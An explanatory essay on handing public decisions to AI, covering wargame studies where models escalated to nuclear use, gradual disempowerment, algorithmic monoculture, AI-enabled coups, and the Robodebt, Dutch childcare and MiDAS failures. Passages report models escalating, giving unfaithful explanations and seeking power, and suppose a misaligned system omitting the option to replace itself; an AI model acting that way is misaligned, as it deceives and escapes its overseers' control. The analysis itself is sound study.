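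At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two occurred when the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit.

The game's rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and enough territory won the game. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces gave a player an advantage, and civilian deaths did not lower the score. This is close to the machine Wiener imagined in 1960, which wins on points. Payne's result is therefore better evidence of what models do under a bad objective than of what they would advise a real president. He also had no human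 players for comparison, and he notes that 21 games are too few to establish every finding.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint when models answered single questions. Eight models advised on 151 expert-written situations, with different countries in the deciding role, and answered each prompt five times. In the 76 crisis situations, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

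| Study | Task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Run a country for 14 days | 0–0.2% of actions (about 7% without safety training) |
| Payne | Beat a rival over up to 40 turns | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one question | Under 2% of answers |

These percentages count different things. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 was in both 2026 studies and used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, so counting by game explains only part of the difference. The scoring rule and the opponents' attacks may explain much of the rest.

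Jensen and colleagues found that nuclear threats and use together made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model. When given the same crisis prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. This weakens a standard argument for giving machines power, that they treat like cases alike. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation and shuffled the options on each run. An operator could reduce the random variation, but would still have to test whether the order of the options changes the answer. The study also has no human baseline, and experts might be inconsistent too if asked five times.

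### Borrowing the tests of administrative law

Few powers resemble the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an institution needs a way to decide which of the others to delegate and which to keep in human hands. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws tests for this from American administrative law. Congress has long delegated power to agencies that know more than it does and may pursue aims of their own. Courts and legislators have had to control these agencies without matching their expertise. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, for example to propose the level of risk at which a company must test a model more thoroughly, but his tests would also suit the benefits agency.

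Caputo begins with what an institution may delegate. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must delegate explicitly on questions of major importance. He suggests that institutions might reserve some decisions entirely for humans, such as those about the military use of autonomous AI, or let AI handle them only under close human direction. For the benefits agency, parliament would decide whether software may stop anyone's income, and for what reasons. Estonia's bill similarly requires a special law for automated discretionary decisions.

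The other tests concern procedure. Courts that cannot judge whether an agency's decision was right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than plausible ones it invented later. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and respond to public comments, which may bring in knowledge they lack. Caputo thinks it can be sensible to rely on superior expertise, whether an agency's or an AI's, when these controls are in place.

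The "intelligible principle" is a weak barrier in practice, because 1935 is the only year in which the US Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking one. The demand for true reasons is also harder to apply to language models. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow an irrelevant pattern in their prompts, such as the correct answer always being "A", and then write an explanation that did not mention it. Caputo hopes that research into models' internal workings will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Administrative law also works partly because officials dislike having judges overturn their decisions. Software has no such motive, so the pressure has to fall on the people who run it. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says the two fields differ in many ways.

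One of the cases he cites comes closer to a usable test. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether officials must hold a hearing before stopping someone's disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far a further safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing first for people on welfare, who may have nothing else to live on.

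The benefits agency can calculate this balance. About 86% of the people it flags are honest, and some of them would lose their homes if their payments stopped. If an official spent an hour with each of the 57,500 flagged people before any money stopped, and recognised every honest one, preventing each wrongful suspension would take about 70 minutes of work. If officials recognised only half of the honest people, it would take about 140 minutes, which is still little work compared with the harm of an eviction.

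## The case that many small delegations add up to a loss of control

Some researchers think people could lose control of their institutions through the combined effect of thousands of separate handovers to machines, most of which would pass a careful assessment. They would worry even if the benefits agency did everything its critics have asked so far, by having an official spend an hour with each person it flags, publishing its error rate and leaving every suspension to a human.

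Automating public offices one at a time can weaken officials' power to refuse. If one office in a hundred can run without staff, a strike by civil servants still stops 99% of the government's work. If ninety can, a strike stops only 10%, and ministers can wait for it to end. Each office's assessment would show a large saving in wages and, if it covered the subject at all, a drop of one percentage point in the share of work a strike could stop. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. There is therefore no single proposal that somebody could reject to prevent it.

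*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) finds the same gap in the law. Data protection law gives rights to individuals, and the EU's AI Act sorts systems by what people use them for. Neither deals well with how much power all the systems together have shifted. The paper proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and designing checks and balances among the four. It does not claim that AI is a person, but the label "actor" could still mislead. The agency's director chooses how suspicious a case must look, and she might be glad to share the blame with an "actor".

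### Why states need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot work without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and it needs most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Even a dictator therefore has some reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. The influence people have because they are needed is easy to overlook, since no society has ever been without it.

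AI could weaken citizens' influence over their government. If software does most work, more tax will come from the profits of its owners, and the government will lose less revenue when citizens are ill or badly educated. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce a government's need for police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or decline to protect a hated ruler. If software also drafts and interprets the law, the law may become too complex for citizens to use without more software.

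Kulveit and colleagues support this with historical examples. South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and they later became democracies. "Rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. These examples make the link plausible, but Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found oil, so good institutions may outlast the conditions that helped to create them. However, Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, so it is a poor test of what happens in a state that doesn't need its citizens.

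In the economy, competition pushes companies to delegate decisions to machines, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a faster rival that doesn't. Labour now receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so people mostly work to supply other people. If wages shrink, workers will have less influence as customers. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would make the machines harder to do without.

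Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people's share of economic decisions falls towards zero, but they stay rich, perhaps richer than now, so official statistics would show prosperity. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

The argument about culture is the most speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Software that creates and spreads ideas by itself would remove that limit.

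Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another can shift the burden onto the second. If the state taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, for instance, citizens who once funded the government would live on its payments, and it would gain a hold over them just as it stopped needing them. A country that paid 50 million adults through a system like the benefits agency's would wrongly cut off about 2.5 million of them.

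Influence between the systems can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to sway both lawmakers and public opinion. All of this can happen without a plot, with each office and company following its own incentives and each AI system doing exactly what its users ask.

### Who writes the draft

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the example of imperial China to describe how such a shift could happen inside a government while officials keep their right to decide. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate power in his own hands, and then had more reports than he could read. Secretaries began to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve these drafts, but he usually did, because rejecting a competent one meant working out an answer himself.

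Earlier Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to get around a slow bureaucracy. The messengers gradually began to decide which reports reached the emperor first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine that arrived after he had approved a military campaign came too late to affect it.

A language model does the messengers' job when it selects documents for an official, and the secretaries' job when it drafts her decision. She then has less control than the principal in Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority, who can learn what each option is worth by making the effort. If the agency's software assembles each file and leaves out a landlord's letter that explains a shared address, an official who reads the whole file carefully will still suspend the wrong person. The software therefore partly determines the outcome even in the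 one file in ten that she has time to study.

Niu also ran a statistical test on ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024, comparing a United Nations index of online public services with a database of AI failures drawn from public sources such as press reports. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index's 0-to-1 scale, the chance that the database recorded any failure there the next year fell by about ten percentage points. This fits the idea that a smooth digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them.

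The evidence is thin. The test covers 80 country-years, and its main result is significant only at the 10% level. A second calculation reaches the 5% level but uses only six of the countries. Niu also accepts that the data cannot show whether a country with fewer recorded failures has fewer failures or just records fewer of them. Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show that harm can build up quietly in highly digital states, but not how often.

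One of Niu's remedies would be useful even if the statistics were wrong. For each case, the software would list the documents it found but did not show the official, and the reason it left out each one. An auditor could then check whether the software leaves out landlords' letters more often than employers' reports.

### Refused everywhere

Many agencies may also buy software from the same few suppliers, and then the agencies' mistakes will affect the same people. Suppose the 990,000 honest recipients deal with three offices, for income support, housing and health costs, and each office wrongly refuses 5% of them.

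| | Errors independent | All three offices share one system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 148,500 | 148,500 |
| People refused at least once | about 141,200 | 49,500 |
| People refused by all three | about 124 | 49,500 |

Each office makes the same number of mistakes in both columns, so an assessment of any one office would find no difference. Sharing a system even reduces the number of people who are wrongly refused. But a family that loses only its housing support can often get by on its other benefits, while a family that loses all three at once may have nothing.

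Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and propose a measure of it. For *k* decision-makers,

*H* = (share of people whom all *k* fail) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ),

where *f*ᵢ is the share of people whom decision-maker *i* fails. If the errors are independent, *H* is 1. In the example with a shared system, it is 0.05 / 0.05³, or 400.

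Real cases lie between these extremes, and human officials do not start at 1, because they share prejudices too. But prejudice varies from one employer to another. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American hiring in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview, so an applicant whom one firm treats unfairly has a chance at the next. That chance shrinks if both firms use the same software. More than 700 companies used hiring tools from a single supplier, HireVue.

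In the experiments, models that shared training data reliably failed the same individuals more often. The results were mixed for models built on a shared foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Adding a small new layer to an unchanged foundation model led to more shared failures than retraining the whole model. The experiments used old foundation models, CLIP and RoBERTa. An agency that only writes instructions for a commercial language model adapts the model even less, which might make shared errors more common, but the experiments did not test that.

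Sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own recruiter or a shared ranking that is somewhat more accurate. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the ranking whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. When both use it, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on a list with the same errors, whereas its own recruiter would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh. The problem disappears if the ranking is accurate enough.

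This is a proof about an imaginary market, and another theoretical paper is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest loss of overall welfare in a hiring market where firms take advice. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, but leaves open how much harm it does in other models. Neither result is of much use to the benefits agency, because public offices do not compete for recipients as firms compete for staff. Overall welfare can also be high while the same applicant gets no job anywhere, and that harm matters most when the "market" is a person's only source of income.

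### When a few people no longer need the many

The drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen without anyone intending it, but AI could also help someone take power deliberately. A coup normally depends on many people's cooperation. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let a small group seize power without that cooperation.

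*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots that obey every order. Others might take over an existing automated army by bribing insiders, hiding instructions in its software or hacking it. A successful hacker would not only disable the army but also control it. In a scenario from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the plotters are an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers, who have unrestricted access to the company's next system before anyone else. No such coup has happened, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests on the claim that past plotters needed many helpers, which history supports, and the forecast that future AI could do the helpers' work.

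The benefits agency could add slightly to this danger. A minister who wants to stop payments to striking workers now needs hundreds of officials to cooperate, and any of them can tell a journalist. Once suspension is automatic, he may need only one engineer to change one rule. Assessors can catch this in an ordinary assessment if they ask how many people must agree to a change and who outside the agency can see it. But the danger also depends on how many other offices have the same weakness. A plotter needs only three accomplices if one person can change the rules at each of the tax office, the police and the benefits agency.

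### Systems with aims of their own

AI systems might also gain power that nobody meant them to have. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of research, explains that such a system might seek power over people because staying in operation and gaining influence would help it achieve almost any goal. It could use soft power, such as personal persuasion, or hard power, such as threats, and deception would help with both. The survey cites a study in which Alexander Pan and colleagues found that software agents trained to score points in text adventure games tended to seek power. This finding supports the general tendency but is little evidence of what a system would do in a ministry.

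A misaligned system in public office could act through the position people had given it, without having to break in anywhere. If it drafted a contract for the agency's next software, it could write conditions that only it could meet. If it prepared options for a minister, it could leave out the option of replacing it. People plotting to seize power would face the same problem, because once they had replaced their human accomplices with software, they would have nobody to tell them whether it was still working for them.

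If the danger came from a system's aims, developers could in principle remove it by correcting those aims. Gradual disempowerment would need a different remedy, because a government run by perfectly obedient systems might still stop needing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

### Would anyone stop it?

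*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that these scenarios include the feedback that speeds up the drift but none that slows it down. They show people mostly watching, when in real life people also interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. A uniform drift across the world is also unlikely, because the EU protects workers more than the United States does and China's ruling party keeps a tighter hold on its economy.

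This is a fair criticism of the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. It does less to show that resistance would work, because the machine-breakers lost. Jedlička does not predict a calm correction, and thinks that even the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict between people who depend on the industry and people it has displaced.

Elections, courts and competition could also correct the drift. Voters can remove a government that automates badly, and a Dutch court ended the fraud-detection scheme SyRI. Pensioners are perhaps the best counterexample. Most do no paid work and none serve in the army, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections may continue while software shapes politicians' choices and carries them out. Competition may make things worse, because a country that limits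 AI could fall behind one that does not. Pensioners do show that the vote can protect people whose labour the state does not need. But they live among workers whom it still needs, and no country has tested whether the vote would protect people if the state needed nobody's labour.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that governments may not notice the loss of control in time. Visible crises draw money and experts away from slow problems until too few people are left who could question the machines. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people had formal ways to contest decisions. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose, so they illustrate the argument but are not a forecast.

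AI may also strengthen citizens. A woman who cannot afford a lawyer can have a language model write her appeal, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI "delegates" to represent people's interests. But the benefit depends on how the institution responds. If half of the 49,500 wrongly suspended people appealed instead of a tenth, an office that decides 500 cases a week would need almost a year to get through them. The agency would then be tempted to automate appeals, so that one program would decide the rent appeal another had written. The woman would still be better off if she won, but it is less clear whether she would have gained any influence over the agency.

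The argument yields few testable predictions, which is the hardest objection to answer. It gives no date, and rising prosperity does not count against it, because prosperity would also rise under relative disempowerment. Niu's quiet records have the same flaw. Some steps in the argument rest on evidence: states have depended on taxes and soldiers, industries have bought political influence, and models trained on the same data make similar mistakes. The claims that AI will replace most human work, that governments will then stop responding to people, and that nobody will be able to reverse this are extrapolations.

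Defenders can make the argument more testable by predicting its intermediate steps. For example, they could predict that as the share of tax that comes from wages falls, governments will spend less on education and respond more slowly to what voters want. If the most automated countries showed no such change over a decade or two, that would count heavily against the theory. But if the theory is right, waiting for the result could be harmful.

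### Measuring the total

Only a body that looks across the whole government, such as a parliament's audit office, could collect the evidence, and it could start now. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's and AI's shares of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how complex legislation has become. For public administration, the audit office could add measures for each of the dangers.

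| Danger | What to measure across government |
|---|---|
| The state needs its people less | The share of tax that comes from wages; the share of offices that could keep working through a strike |
| Officials only sign | How often they change a system's proposal after reading the original documents |
| The same error everywhere | How many people several offices refuse, compared with the number expected from independent errors |
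| A few people take control | The smallest number of people who could together change the rules for benefits, tax and police |
| Systems gain influence | The number of contracts and policies in which a system helped to draft the terms of its own use |

These numbers would need careful reading, because officials who rarely change a proposal may be careless, or the proposals may be good. Nobody knows what level of any measure would be dangerous (Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points among the open questions), so a steady trend would be more informative than a single figure. Counting the people whom several offices refuse would also mean linking the offices' records, which is uncomfortably close to what SyRI did. A statistics office could link the records for a random sample of people, without passing any names to the agencies.

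The results could change an individual agency's decision. Suppose the benefits agency learns that the housing and health offices already use the system it wants to buy, which wrongly flags 5% of honest people. It could instead choose a different system that wrongly flags 6%. Judged by the agency's figures alone, this would be a mistake, because it would wrongly suspend 9,900 more people. But if the two systems' errors were independent, the number of honest people refused by all three offices would fall from 49,500 to 2,970.

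## Were the harms of failed systems visible beforehand?

The benefits agency can act on a figure like that only if somebody works it out before launch and shows it to the person who decides. Past failures give some idea of which step was missed. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, a better assessment would not have prevented it. If the harm would have shown up in a simple check that nobody made, assessment is the obvious remedy. But if officials knew about the harm and went ahead anyway, more paperwork would probably have changed little.

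Three schemes against overpayment and fraud have left enough records to compare: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and MiDAS, which the US state of Michigan used to police unemployment benefits.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office often has only a total for the year. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had 866,857 cases of mismatch between the two sets of figures, from three tax years. Its staff examined about 20,000 such cases a year. Officials proposed to let software deal with the rest, and in March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the plan, with projected gross savings of A$1.1 billion.

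The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described the process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). When the figures disagreed, the department wrote to the recipient and told her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or confirmed the total, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights of the period her employer had named. Wherever this averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back and could add a 10% penalty.

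Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. An income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by A$450, so the software calculates that the department overpaid her by that amount in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she gets a demand for A$5,850 although she owes nothing.

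If *Y* is a person's income for the year, *n* the number of fortnights on benefits, *a* the amount she may earn freely and *t* the rate at which she loses benefit, the debt is

*n* × *t* × (*Y*/26 − *a*),

up to the full benefit for those fortnights. Her real earnings while she was on benefits do not appear in the formula, although they were what the law required officials to use. Three people with the same yearly total would therefore get the same bill:

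| Each earned A$26,000 and spent 13 fortnights on benefits | Real earnings per fortnight on benefits | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked only while off benefits | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Worked all year and hid the wages | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Worked only while on benefits and hid the wages | A$2,000 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

Averaging works for anyone with a steady wage, as in the middle row, which may be why it seemed reasonable. Many people on benefits don't have a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging serves students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Employers could have prevented some false debts by giving the exact dates of a job, but they only had to give the tax year.

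From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the number of cases its staff used to review in a year. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice* counts about 433,000 people with debts, including some from whom the department never collected money. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people in a class action received about A$112 million in 2022, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the Royal Commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices.

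### What Australian officials knew

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces many of the officials' emails, so readers can follow the warnings almost week by week. In July 2014 a lawyer at Human Services worried that the debts would be inaccurate and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. One of the scheme's designers replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

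The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, raised stronger objections. In November 2014 one of its policy officials, David Mason, wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the law and that the debts could be wrong. He added that "we can't see how such decisions could be defended in a tribunal or court". A departmental lawyer reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in December. In January 2015 colleagues warned that a significant proportion of debts could be incorrect.

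Human Services also had its own analysis, from December 2014, which found that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. That figure may have looked tolerable because overstated and understated debts can partly cancel out in an average. In the table above, one person's false debt of A$5,850 is partly offset by another person's bill that is A$650 too low.

The department's staff and lawyers had also discussed inaccurate debts and generally agreed that internal reviews and appeals would correct them. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, which undermined that assumption. Someone who has moved house and never sees the letter won't appeal. But managers expanded the scheme without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

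None of this reached the Cabinet committee in a useful form. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to the committee a month later left out averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

The two inquiries disagree about how many people acted dishonestly. The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had stopped relying on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services about the use of averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017, when the scheme was already running. The National Anti-Corruption Commission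 cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had relied on his department's advice and had 51 proposals in that budget. It also accepted that two of the designers honestly thought the scheme was lawful, because staff had long used averaging as a last resort. It put much of the blame on haste, pressure from above and the compliance staff's "profound ignorance of social security law".

So people in both departments knew this, but not everyone who worked on the scheme did, and some who knew kept it to themselves. Two Social Services officials later recalled that they had found the idea laughable, or bad enough to make them want to swear, but neither told Human Services.

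Little of the harm was specific to software. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names. But a clerk with a calculator would also have arrived at A$5,850. Managers chose to make recipients disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Managers also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, and the software let them treat hundreds of thousands of people this way.

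An assessor could have exposed the fault by asking what result the system would produce for somebody who worked for half the year and never answered the letter. Asking whether the plan was lawful would not have been enough, because an early draft had a checklist with a box for whether legislation was required, and somebody had filled in "no". The investigators found no evidence that a Human Services lawyer was involved in that answer. They concluded that an independent lawyer should give a written opinion on such proposals, and that ministers should receive the opinion with the proposal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had made similar recommendations and also wanted departments to consult frontline staff and welfare groups before changing the system.

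### A missing receipt in the Netherlands

In Australia, officials departed from a law that protected recipients, whereas in the Netherlands, much of the harm came from the law as officials and judges interpreted it.

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, and the parents pay the rest. For years, the tax authority demanded back a full year's benefit if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share. Suppose her childcare cost €12,000, the state contributed €10,000, and she could prove payments of only €11,900. She would have owed about €83 if the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the shortfall, but under its rule she owed the full €10,000.

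The country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and told them to repay thousands of euros. The head of the Dutch Data Protection Authority considered the seriousness of the court's rulings against the parents unprecedented.

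Software helped determine which parents came under suspicion. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, in order to catch errors and possible fraud early. It was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators. The privacy association IAPP notes that one of these was second nationality. An official then checked the applications the model selected.

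The Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of second nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationality in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to be selected for checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022).

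Fixing one of the two harms would not necessarily have fixed the other. If the authority had kept the model but recovered money in proportion, parents of foreign descent would still have faced unfair suspicion, but they would have had to repay only €83 for a missing €100 receipt. If it had removed nationality from the model but kept the all-or-nothing rule, it might have ruined about as many families, though not the same ones. The model played no part in some victims' cases, because special teams investigated all the customers of a suspect childcare agency together.

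In May 2026 a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). A halt would prevent the kind of harm the model caused, but it would not protect a parent whom officials picked at random and then punished under a harsh recovery rule.

The evidence of what officials knew before launch is weaker in the Dutch case than in the Australian one. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that the tax authority did not assess the model's risks to human rights before using it. An assessment would have had little to uncover, because somebody had decided to let nationality count, and anyone who read a repayment demand could see what the all-or-nothing rule did.

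The best-known internal warning came later, in March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that its conduct in one of the group investigations had been reprehensible and that it should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow this advice, and the public learned of her memo only in 2020. The memo is strong evidence that the authority disregarded harm as it was happening, but it can't show what anyone knew when the model went into use.

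A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government, and the cabinet resigned the next month. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the inquiry also found that there was institutional bias and that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament.

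Asking two questions would have exposed most of this before launch: would the authority be willing to tell applicants that a second passport counted against them, and how much could a parent lose over the smallest possible mistake? Most assessments of an algorithm would include something like the question about nationality, but an assessor who examined only the model would probably never ask how much a parent would have to repay.

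### Which cases Michigan's 93% covers

Michigan introduced MiDAS to make its unemployment agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Government Technology reports that the system ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and also decided old cases going back to 2007. It compared what claimants and employers had reported and could treat a discrepancy as fraud. At the time, state law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

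One frequent error, very similar to Robodebt's, was to average a person's earnings over a whole quarter. If a man earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging showed him earning about $462 every week. He therefore appeared to have worked while claiming benefits and to have concealed it.

A claimant named Martin was paid every two weeks at her part-time job, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she actually earned each week. According to Northern Express, MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud without any human review, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name.

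Many accounts state that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. Reviewers obtained that figure from one group of cases and much lower ones from others:

| Group of cases | Reviewed | Fraud finding reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer decided alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Staff had some involvement (reviewed by May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Fraud penalties that nobody had appealed (August 2017) | Over 62,000 | About 44,000 | About 70% |

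The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades (2017), the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud decision upheld. That figure measures something different from all three rows because it covers only people who appealed, who may have had stronger cases than those who did not.

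These figures are shares of accusations, not of claimants. As with the benefits agency's system, most flags can be wrong even if the software flags few honest people. This became a disaster in Michigan because the state treated a flag as a finding of guilt.

A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had received the right amount. In the group with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found no overpayment in only 5% of the reversed cases. In 72%, or nearly 5,000 cases, it had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't. Some real fraud may have gone unpunished as a result, but that was acceptable because the state had accused people of a crime without evidence of what they earned each week.

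The state agreed to refund US$20.8 million after its review. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state later settled for US$20 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. This figure is only a rough guide, because in May 2017 the agency gave the same number for everyone whose case it was reviewing.

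Some hardship in Michigan had nothing to do with MiDAS. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) notes that legislators had restricted eligibility two years before the system arrived. The share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits later fell from 40% to 27%, and better software would not have restored eligibility to people the new law excluded. The law also set the fourfold penalty. Management chose to let the computer decide alone and failed to notify people properly, so some missed the deadline to appeal. The agency also used averaging, which produced false findings even where staff were involved.

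The clearest warnings in Michigan came after the system launched in October 2013. In September 2014 the consultants CSG reported difficulties with converted data from old cases. In August 2015, the month the computer stopped deciding alone, the law professor Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015) that the state's search for fraud was too broad and was catching innocent people. These warnings are little evidence that managers knew at launch how badly the system would perform. But they could easily have found out by phoning the claimants and employers in 20 of its fraud findings, about 19 of which would have proved wrong. They could also have asked what evidence showed that a claimant *meant* to deceive the agency, since a mismatch between two figures can't show intent by itself.

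### Ignorance, error or disregard

In each of these cases, someone could have obtained the facts needed to foresee the harm. Michigan's case looks most like an error that nobody checked for. In the Netherlands, officials failed to examine the model and then disregarded what they learned about the people it helped to select. Australia's case comes closest to disregard from the start, though some individuals made honest mistakes. A pressing immediate interest is the one of Merton's causes that fits Australia best, because the government had already included the savings in its budget.

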